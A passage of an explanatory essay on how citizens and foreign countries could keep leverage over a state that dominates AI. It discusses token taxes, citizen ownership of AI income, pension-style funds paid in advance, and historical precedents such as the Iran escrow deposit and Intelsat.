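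Citizens could own computing power instead of shares. In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of it to use, sell or donate. A slice of a data center is only a legal claim, because the operator can switch it off. Drago and Laine hope that people will eventually own machines that run powerful models at home, as they now own phones. A government would find it harder to cut off millions of household computers than one data center. But it would need citizens' computing power only if it had too little of its own, and the most capable systems run in data centers today.

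### Taxing AI use and keeping people worth taxing

The tokens tax in *Position* is a surcharge on what final customers pay for AI. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Businesses that bought AI to make other products would be exempt, so the tax would not discourage investment. The cloud provider running the model would check the company's token count. If that failed, a standard rate based on average use would apply, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Reliable methods for the first two steps do not exist yet, and companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own machines.

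A tax on AI services that only final customers pay would give the government a reason to keep people able to buy those services. People could then reduce the government's revenue by buying less. This leverage would be weak if AI companies earned most of their income from other businesses, or if people paid for AI out of government benefits. People would also find it hard to boycott a service they needed for banking or medical advice.

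Drago and Laine hope to keep people economically useful through technologies such as software that keeps a person in charge, robots that small companies can train for their own tasks, and ways for people to control and sell access to their own data. Staying useful would restore citizens' original leverage, because they could withhold skills and knowledge that others needed.

They expect human workers to become less competitive eventually, and propose a second stage in which each AI agent would work for one person. A retired plumber's agent might use his knowledge of old houses to advise builders and earn him an income. The government would tax his income rather than the agent's activity, so it would still depend on taxpayers. They would also forbid AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The weak point is that the agent may stop needing the plumber. If it learned everything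 he knew in its first year, a company could replace him with a copy of the agent unless the law reserved the income for him, which would make that income a kind of dividend.

Competition between states would work against this plan, as Drago and Laine's own argument about incentives implies, but the leading state could accept the delay because a large lead gives it time.

### Settling the terms while citizens still have leverage

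Suppose a city plans to replace its bus drivers with self-driving buses in five years and promises them a generous pension afterward. Today a strike would cost the city 30 units, so the drivers can bargain for a pension worth 20. After the switch, a strike would cost the city nothing, and it could stop paying the pension. Foreign governments that hope for a share of AI gains face the same commitment problem. While they can still stop the buses, the drivers would do better to insist that the city put money into a pension fund it does not control.

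In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the American west coast accepted new machinery in exchange for about $5 million a year from employers, paid into a fund that supported early retirement and guaranteed a minimum amount of pay. The employers had a reason to keep paying because the dockworkers could still close the ports. A workforce facing complete automation would need more of the money in advance, because it could not enforce later payments by striking.

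*Position* calls for an early token tax for the same reason. Drago and Laine want to prolong the period when humans and AI work together, partly to give people time to organize and acquire assets. If most workers lost their jobs between one election and the next, the political system might not respond in time.

Acting early is difficult because nobody knows which companies will make the money, or how much. A constitution that reserved 10% of AI companies' profits for citizens might capture almost nothing if the profits appeared in chipmakers or overseas subsidiaries. If legislators could easily correct the rule, they could also easily repeal it, just as Alaska's legislators easily ignored the state's formula.

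Constitutional protection also depends on people who will enforce it. AI that follows the law could help, but only until a ruler changes the law. Citizens are safer if they directly hold something the government needs than if a law entitles them to money the government holds. Few current proposals would give citizens that kind of direct control, and public funds that pay yearly dividends would not.

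### Why citizens who own AI income may not want to share it

Citizens who owned AI income would have more power to make their government keep its promises to foreigners, but less reason to use that power. Suppose the leading state earns $10,000 of AI income per citizen and has promised a tenth of it abroad. If citizens own the income, each receives $9,000 if the state keeps its promise and $10,000 if it doesn't. Every candidate could tell voters exactly how much the foreign payments cost them, whereas voters might hardly notice the payments if the income went to the treasury.

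Alaska's legislators cut a payment to their own voters by more than two thirds when money was short, so payments to people who cannot vote would probably be less secure. The 1980 plan also shows that people who share a rent may try to keep newcomers from getting an equal share. A federal court struck down the plan, but no court above the leading state could make it treat foreigners equally.

Citizen ownership could make the promise more reliable while the state still needs foreign suppliers, although it makes the promise less reliable after that. If suppliers responded to a broken promise by withholding chips, and this cut AI income by 20%, each citizen would end up with $8,000 instead of $9,000. Voters would then have a personal reason to punish the leader who broke it. In this example, breaking the promise would leave citizens better off only if retaliation cut AI income by less than 10%.

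### What other countries could hold in advance

The leading state could reduce this problem by handing over assets or control before it became dominant. Other countries would then depend less on its future voters and judges.

| What other countries would have | How the leading state could take it back |
|---|---|
| A promise of yearly payments | Stop paying |
| Shares in its AI companies | Freeze or cancel the shares |
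| A tax on AI sales to their own residents | Threaten tariffs or stop selling |
| A deposit in a neutral country | Refuse to add to it, or pressure the country holding it |
| Data centers on their own territory | Withhold new chips and software, or use force |
| Control of something the AI system needs | Build a replacement |

Shares may not be much more secure than a promise, because the leading state's courts would decide who owned them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in response to its invasion of Ukraine. They weren't trying to save money, but the case shows how quickly a government can block access to assets within its reach.

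Countries that taxed AI use would collect the money themselves, so the leading state would not have to vote to pay them. *Position* proposes taxing AI where customers use it, which would also bring revenue to countries without AI companies. The leading state could threaten to punish countries that imposed the tax, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. *Position* suggests that countries act together, since the European Union has passed technology laws despite American opposition. The leading state could still cut off AI sales to the whole group, though its companies would lose those customers.

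A deposit can work between governments that do not trust each other. In 1981, as part of the agreement that freed American hostages in Tehran, Iran left $1 billion with a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against it at a tribunal in The Hague. American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion. Payment did not depend on Iranian voters or judges, because the money was already outside Iran. But the deposit secured only the money already in it. Iran had also promised to add more whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and it stopped doing so in the 1990s.

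Data centers abroad would still be useful to other countries if all payments stopped. The leading state could make them less useful by withholding repairs and newer models, and their chips would be outdated within several years. It might also have built in a way to switch them off. Copies of the AI models would be harder to take back, but they would also become outdated, and giving them to many governments would make theft and misuse more likely.

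Shared control comes closest to giving foreigners something they can withhold. In 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat to run a worldwide satellite network. An American company held about 61% of the shares at first, but other countries controlled the ground stations on their territory, which the satellites needed to carry calls there. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board. The United States accepted less control over a technology it had led, partly because the network was worth more with other countries in it. An AI system might not need foreign partners unless its designers built in that need, for example by requiring keys held in several countries to run it. That requirement would not constrain a state for long if the state could build a second system that worked without the keys.

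None of these arrangements would hold against a state that was willing to seize assets abroad by force and would lose almost nothing by doing so. But seizing a data center takes an attack that other governments and the state's own citizens could see, whereas a state can end yearly payments just by not sending the next one. Handing over assets also needs majority support only once, at a time when the leading state still wants foreign chips and fears sabotage. Payments would need that support every year, even after those reasons were gone. However, the state would have to give up valuable assets before it knew whether it would ever become dominant, so it would probably hand over less than it would be willing to promise.
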